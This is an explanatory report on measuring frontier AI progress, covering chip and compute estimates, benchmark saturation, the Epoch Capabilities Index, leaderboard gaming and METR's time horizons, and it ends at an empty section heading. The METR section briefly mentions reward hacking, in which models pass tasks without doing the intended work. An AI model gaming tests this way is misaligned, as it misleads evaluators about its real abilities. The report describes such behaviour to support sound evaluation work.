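| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An internal OpenAI memo and one large known site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its data centers in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million or so | Google's statement that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business |
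| Meta's frontier lab | Perhaps half of Meta's total of up to 2.3 million | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the chips in operation, depending on how long chips take to be installed. The labs inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run openly available models, or work on images, biology and robotics. Chip sales can therefore surge because advertising systems have improved, with no effect on frontier AI capability.

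Frontier developers can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

and it doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, or t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. After five years it is about 84%, and before the end of the sixth year it would pass 100%. At some point before then, either the two companies slow down or the whole industry speeds up.

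The result is sensitive to how fast the total grows. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, the share doubles in about 1.6 years and reaches 100% in under four. The assumption of fourfold growth fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, while Epoch AI puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Both rates are for spending, and computing power grows somewhat faster because chips keep improving.

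For now, global chip sales are only a rough guide to how much computing power frontier developers have, and estimates for each developer are better where they exist. As the leading companies run out of room to expand, the global figure should become more informative, because their growth will depend on how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up the whole economy.

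### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues tried to turn a slowdown in compute into a delay in capability. Write H for time horizon, T for training compute, E for the compute spent on experiments and M for the algorithmic multiplier, the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of training compute. Their model has two equations:

H = F(M × T)

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation makes time horizon depend on effective compute. The second comes from the economics of innovation. More experiments speed up progress by an amount that depends on λ, while a positive β means that each proportional improvement gets harder to find as methods get better. Dividing the second equation by M shows that M grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/M^β. That rate can stay constant only if M^β grows as fast as E^λ, so M's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E.

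If F is a power law with exponent γ, and training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

growth rate of H = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. With γ at 0.454 and λ/β estimated at 0.95, time horizon grows at about 0.89 times the growth rate of compute. This agrees fairly well with the historical data for OpenAI, whose compute and models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

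The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. This slowdown would delay a model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Milestones that models would reach before 2028 are hardly delayed, and the harder ones are delayed most because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period.

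The evidence for the power law is decent but thin. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the model families, and 95% after correcting for Meta's use of the same text to train its small and large Llama models. But the relationship levelled off slightly at the top. Allowing for diminishing returns raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, so a small bend in the curve matters more than most of the other assumptions. Adding human researchers to the model matters much less, since halving compute growth would then cut the growth of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

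Critics are more likely to attack the assumption that the need for experiments, and so for chips, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems could find much better algorithms without extra hardware, progress could speed up while chip purchases stayed flat. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, calls the compute limit one of the strongest objections to this scenario but concludes there is a good chance the limit won't hold. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if such a feedback loop began.

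The model is also untested at turning points. As long as compute grows at its old rate, the model gives the same forecast as a persistence baseline, so it can do better only when compute growth changes. If time horizons did begin to grow faster in 2024, the strict proportionality may already have failed, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. The model gives a good reason to expect a slowdown in chips to slow capability growth, but its predicted dates deserve little trust.

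### Expectations and easy credit

Chip purchases may measure optimism, because companies buy chips expecting to earn money with them and borrow a growing share of what they spend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

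Anthropic's chip financing illustrates the circularity. The company had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan. A specially created company borrows money to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits from supplying the TPUs, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI reports that most of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported debt pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. When suppliers guarantee their customers' loans, chip sales can rise without any change in what AI can do or what users will pay for it.

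The main reply is that an installed chip performs the same calculations whatever its buyer's motives. xAI filled Colossus 1 with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, so even if xAI had misjudged its own needs, the chips did not sit idle. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in 2026, which would be surprising if the industry had built far too much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) argues that whether the build-out is a bubble depends largely on future demand, and its rough estimates show demand for tokens growing faster than the capacity to produce them.

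That answers the worry about chips that are already running, but future purchases could still fall. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, whose willingness to invest can change quickly. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value without any loss of data center chips.

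If spending on chips stopped growing, the world's stock of computing power would keep growing. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and that annual spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, roughly their past rate. Buyers who added 2 units in the first year would add 2.6 in the next and 3.4 in the year after, so the stock would grow by 87% and then by 60%. A forecaster watching spending would see growth stop at once, even though growth in the computing power available to developers would slow over several years.

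AI chips probably last only three to six years, so if a deeper slump kept purchases very low for that long, much of the stock would wear out before anyone replaced it.

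## Benchmark saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chip counts show how much computing power developers have for building models. Checking whether the models have improved requires testing them, usually on benchmarks. A single benchmark tracks progress poorly because its scores barely change with ability outside a narrow range.

### Why progress seems to stall near the top

As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to trace an S-shaped curve. A common formula for it is the logistic function,

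score = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x is how far the model's ability lies above the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows what happens when ability rises in equal steps.

| Ability above difficulty (x) | Score | Gain from the last step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 2% |

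Someone who sees only the scores would think progress had almost stopped. In the lower half of the curve, the same steady progress looks like it is accelerating, because the score rises from 5% to 12%, then 27%, then 50%. Most benchmarks will therefore seem to show a speed-up followed by a slowdown, even if models improve at a constant rate.

Scores near the top are also imprecise. On a 48-question test, going from 24 right answers to 25 raises estimated ability by 0.08 units, while going from 46 to 47 raises it by 0.7. At 48 the formula gives infinite ability, so a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is well above the benchmark's difficulty.

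A ceiling can also make unequal developers look alike. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose effective compute grows slowly eventually catches up with one whose compute grows much faster, because both approach the limit. The gap keeps widening if one instead counts how many times the error rate has halved. The paper estimates that each halving takes roughly 90 times the training compute. Which measure is better depends on what people want from the model. An engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours gains little from further improvement once the agent is nearly always right, while one who wants it to work alone for as long as possible keeps benefiting.

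### FrontierMath, from 13% to 100%

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, shows how quickly scores on a hard benchmark can rise. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public, so Epoch AI tests models on the other 48. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, solved 18, or 38%, based on the results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

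On 12 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed to solve, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on a revised version of Tier 4 by the end of the month. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

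These results show that by September 2026 the best systems could solve problems of this kind. They can also settle forecasts about the score.

The date of saturation depends on how saturation is defined. By 12 September, models had collectively solved every problem, but no single model achieved a perfect score until later that month. The count of problems ever solved can only rise, and it can rise without a new model. When Epoch AI ran a version of GPT-5.4 ten more times, one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

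How long a benchmark takes to saturate is a poor measure of the pace of progress, because it depends on how hard the designers made the questions and how widely they spread the difficulty. Once the best score reaches 100%, even a much better model can only match it, so flat scores after September 2026 would not be evidence of a slowdown.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is the ECI, which draws on both easy and hard benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced it for AI, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

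score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Two benchmarks on which a model needs an ECI of 145.4 to score 50% can behave quite differently:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
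|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a much shorter range. At an ECI of 174, the current record, the formula predicts scores of 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI.

Results from models tested on both old and new benchmarks help put all the models on one scale. Suppose, with invented scores and slopes of 1, that an old model gets 88% on an old benchmark, which places the model's ability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A newer model gets 98% on the old benchmark and 27% on a new one, which places its ability 4 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the new one's. The new benchmark must therefore be 5 units harder than the old one. If a third model gets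 73% on the new benchmark, its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above the old model's ability, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

Real scores are noisy and many are missing, so Ho and colleagues fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Scores near 0% or 100% are less reliable for comparing models across benchmarks, because a small change in the score can shift the estimates substantially. If the newer model in the example had scored 99% instead of 98% on the old benchmark, the third model's estimated lead would have grown by 0.7 units. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

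The formula depends on capability (C) and difficulty (D) only through the difference between them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, just as 15°C isn't 50% warmer than 10°C.

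Epoch AI describes the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, differing only in position and slope. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale more than others. So the index is probably more reliable for ranking models than for comparing a gain in 2023 with one in 2026.

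A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based test where Gemini models did well. The combined score is still a better guide than most of the individual benchmarks. It explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizon (on a log scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data.

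### What changed in 2026

The original ECI used the single set of values that best fitted the benchmark scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the Bayesian method that Epoch AI switched to in November 2026. The method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model's published ECI is the mean of its capability distribution, with a 90% interval.

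Forecasters can now see how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores themselves hardly changed, moving by about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

The probability distribution that the new method uses for scores cannot produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters such scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula puts a model with 99.9% about 11 ECI points above a model with 99%. The actual effect should be far smaller because a model's other scores should limit its ECI, but the problem will come up more often as models reach 100% on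 more benchmarks.

Old scores also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the trend and 153.1 in data from September 2026. The change is small, but it can distort a backtest, as the Conference Board's revisions can.

### The record and the faster trend

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the ECI. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

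Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the index scores of models that set a record when they were released. The line for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The record rose by only 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by almost 13 in the six months to the release of o1. By June 2026 it had risen by another 20. GPT-5, whose launch disappointed many people, was almost exactly on the line for reasoning models.

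The trend line for reasoning models, extended to 12 November 2026, gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore about five months ahead of the trend, near the top of the interval. This could be the start of another speed-up, but one model isn't enough to establish that, and Epoch AI calculated the trend before changing its method.

The speed-up of 2024 has better support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a series, checked how well each predicted the later part, and repeated this as more data was added. On three of the four measures tested (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted better than a single line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times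 as fast as other models.

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the researchers could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models against those checks. Progress may not have sped up nearly as much in work that is harder to grade.

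In an earlier test, Ho and colleagues used a computer to estimate the date at which the trend bent. The result was April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. The evidence for this speed-up is weaker than it looks, because the same procedure found a speed-up 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. The estimated date is also five months before the first reasoning model, possibly because a line that can bend but not jump has to start climbing early to reach a suddenly higher level.

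### Leaked questions and faulty ones

If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. Researchers call this contamination. FrontierMath can be used to check for it because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to most of the material, while Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the held-out Tier 4 problems and 25% on the rest. If access had helped the model, it should have done worse on the held-out problems. The difference could be due to chance because there are so few problems, and the check would miss a small leak, but it gives no sign of a large one.

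Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem for the first time after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI allows web searches, so this was within the rules, but the answer was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author intended.

Epoch AI has since tried testing AI systems on questions that nobody has answered yet. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Solutions can't leak before someone finds them, but leaks become a risk again once someone does.

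Faulty questions do the most damage near the top of the scale. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%, and the curve places it 3 units above the benchmark's difficulty however capable it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes corrections to two problems, each worth 2 points, which is enough to change a ranking. One had a wording error. Epoch AI fixed it and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. In a public sample problem, several models had given the correct answer to the misprinted question.

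Evaluators can rescale the scores as well as correct the questions. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing score. Forecasters also have to check version numbers, because a change in the questions can be mistaken for a change in the models.

### Tuning to the test, and choosing the test

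A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, even without the actual questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trained older and newer models on the same practice material before testing them. This removed much of the newer models' apparent advantage at a given amount of training compute, which suggests that they had mostly been better prepared for the tests. Giving every model the same practice is a sensible remedy, but it is expensive and requires access to the models' weights or a fine-tuning service, so it is hard to apply to every frontier model.

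Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the ECI understates how far open-weight models are behind. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which helps when developers publish only their best results but doesn't correct for models already tuned to the benchmarks.

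Attention can affect the ECI through the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and how widely a test is used depends partly on fashion. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Three popular coding tests can therefore count for more than one test of a neglected skill. If developers concentrate on coding and evaluators respond by writing more coding tests, the index will rise faster than a broader one would.

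Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, so a forecaster who cares about one of these areas should use the index for that area. Separate indexes don't help with skills that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, has no marking key. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the chance that model A beats model B is

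1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. With a lead of 100 points, A wins 64% of the time. This is the logistic curve again, with rival models taking the place of benchmarks, so the ratings have no maximum. Epoch AI leaves leaderboards of this type out of the ECI for a technical reason, which is that its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

A better reason to leave out Arena votes when tracking capability is that they measure preference. Most visitors can't check a difficult proof, but they can tell whether an answer is friendly, detailed and neatly laid out. The Arena's operators later offered a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which removes some of this effect.

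Developers can also exploit the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena let a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top scorer would have been rated about two standard errors too high on average. The paper also found that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the Arena's data, which they could use to train models that its voters would like.

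The operators replied that any developer could test models before release, that they had published this policy long before, and that the critique contained factual errors. They defended the rankings as a record of what real users prefer. Votes cast after a release should correct a rating that was high by luck, but they won't correct for a company choosing the version voters like most, because that version may really be the most popular. A company planning a consumer chatbot may want to know which model users prefer, but a high rating is weak evidence of an advance in capability.

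### Right once, or right every time

Even a well-made benchmark usually shows whether a model can answer a question but gives little idea of how reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

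The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer a whole family of questions correctly on repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. All five solved every family when one success was enough, so their failures on this exam were mostly lapses in tasks they could do. Some weaker models did almost as well when one success was enough, but failed to solve most families consistently.

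The difference matters for long jobs. If an agent is right 97% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. A series based on single tries would have started at 96% to 98%, almost saturated, while the stricter rule leaves room to measure improvement on the same questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Failures will therefore be more common on these questions than in daily use, so the 86% doesn't show how often leading models fail at easy tasks in general. The remaining weakness is mostly in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

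## METR's time horizon

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, human working time. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The hours measure how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a horizon

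METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR hires professionals in those fields, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

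METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts that setup on a small separate set of tasks, and has the model attempt each test task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task without doing the intended work, and correct the scores. All this takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

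P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, P is 50%. The curve is the same kind as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that β, like h, is fitted for each model.

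Suppose that β is 0.6 (an invented value) and the horizon is two hours. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(0.6 × 2)) = 1/(1 + 3.32) ≈ 23%

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This model fails on almost a quarter of half-hour tasks, yet it completes about one 16-hour task in seven.

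The 50% success rate reflects differences between tasks and between attempts at the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

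### From seven months to under four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's estimates rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in 72 months. METR was fairly confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, or 2-fold to 16-fold annual growth.

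In January 2026, METR replaced the original test, now called version 1.0, with version 1.1. METR (2026) added tasks that had since passed its quality checks, repaired or removed some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack, and moved to different testing software. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The new set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

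A smaller revision followed in March. METR had made a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, according to METR (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had started at about 14.5 hours in February. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March it was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, compared with about four and a half times for GPT-5.

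The interval widened because the model was approaching the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only informative evidence about a model is its results on eight 16-hour tasks, and keep β at 0.6. A model that solves four of them has a horizon of 16 hours. One that solves five has a horizon of 29 hours, and one that solves seven has a horizon of about 150 hours, far longer than any task it attempted. If a model solves all eight, its estimated horizon is infinite. In practice, results on shorter tasks stabilize the fit, but if the model solves nearly all of them, they can't show where its success rate begins to fall.

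When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Forecasters could still conclude that a model measured above that level had passed 16 hours, but not that a model measured at 20 hours was better than one measured at 17.

METR responded by lengthening its scale with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling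 roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

Extending the seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5's horizon gives about 8 hours by September 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months gives about 28 hours, which is closer to the working week that models reached. The tasks changed in between, so the remaining difference is hard to interpret, but the seven-month trend was clearly too slow. In March 2025, METR said that two to four more years on that trend would bring agents capable of a wide range of week-long tasks. Models reached that length in about a year and a half, but only at a 50% success rate on software tasks, which is a narrower achievement than the one METR described.

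### Why publicity barely moves it

The main advantage of the time horizon over searches, headlines and share prices is that public attention does not enter the calculation. A model passes or fails a test task regardless of how many people have heard of it, so g in the first section's equation is close to zero. This holds even though METR's graph is itself closely followed. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says it can seem as if the whole technology world is waiting for the next update.

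Public attention can still influence the time horizon data, partly through METR's choice of models. METR tries to cover notable releases but doesn't promise to, and it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of AI acting on its own. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A model may therefore be missing from the chart only because METR was doing other work.

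The fame of METR's chart also gives developers a reason to optimize their models for it. *How to game the METR plot* argues that success on a few long tasks, through luck or overfitting, can raise a model's horizon considerably. Training on similar tasks could also raise a model's result, as with other benchmarks, even though METR keeps some of its tasks private.

METR's public results also come after a model's release, sometimes weeks later, so a forecaster gets a lead only by extending the trend.

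### What the hours leave out

Almost all of METR's tasks involve computers and code. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a time horizon of a working week in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in some other job.

The tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer with no background could do in two hours. Somebody who knows the project would need less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work. Models also did substantially worse when METR judged their work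 as a whole than when a program checked it.

METR tested this weakness directly in its November 2026 update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

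Tests outside METR also suggest that time horizons overstate what models can do in real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% success, horizons projected from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ECI-based horizons are projections rather than METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the projection. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon could still be useful for forecasting, because real-world horizons would double at the same rate from a lower level, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

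The human times also contain errors, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much they matter. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that several professionals failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

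An error that grows with task length changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, their times would make long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, at about five minutes,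 and the end of 2024, so progress in those years probably looks faster than it was. This doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

### Half the time or four times in five

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody will check. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For the invented model with a two-hour horizon, that is about 24 minutes. GPT-5's real figures were similar: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the day the model was released. Both were about a quarter longer than the previous records.

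METR says the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. If so, the choice between them affects the level of a forecast more than its pace. But the two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. In February 2026, before the regularization fix, METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly 14 times its 80% horizon, compared with five and a half times for GPT-5. A forecaster who watched only the 50% figure would have thought AI's ability to complete tasks reliably was improving faster than it was.

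Time horizons at higher success rates are much harder to measure. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate, just as faulty questions distort benchmark scores near the maximum.

### Costa's audit of the evidence

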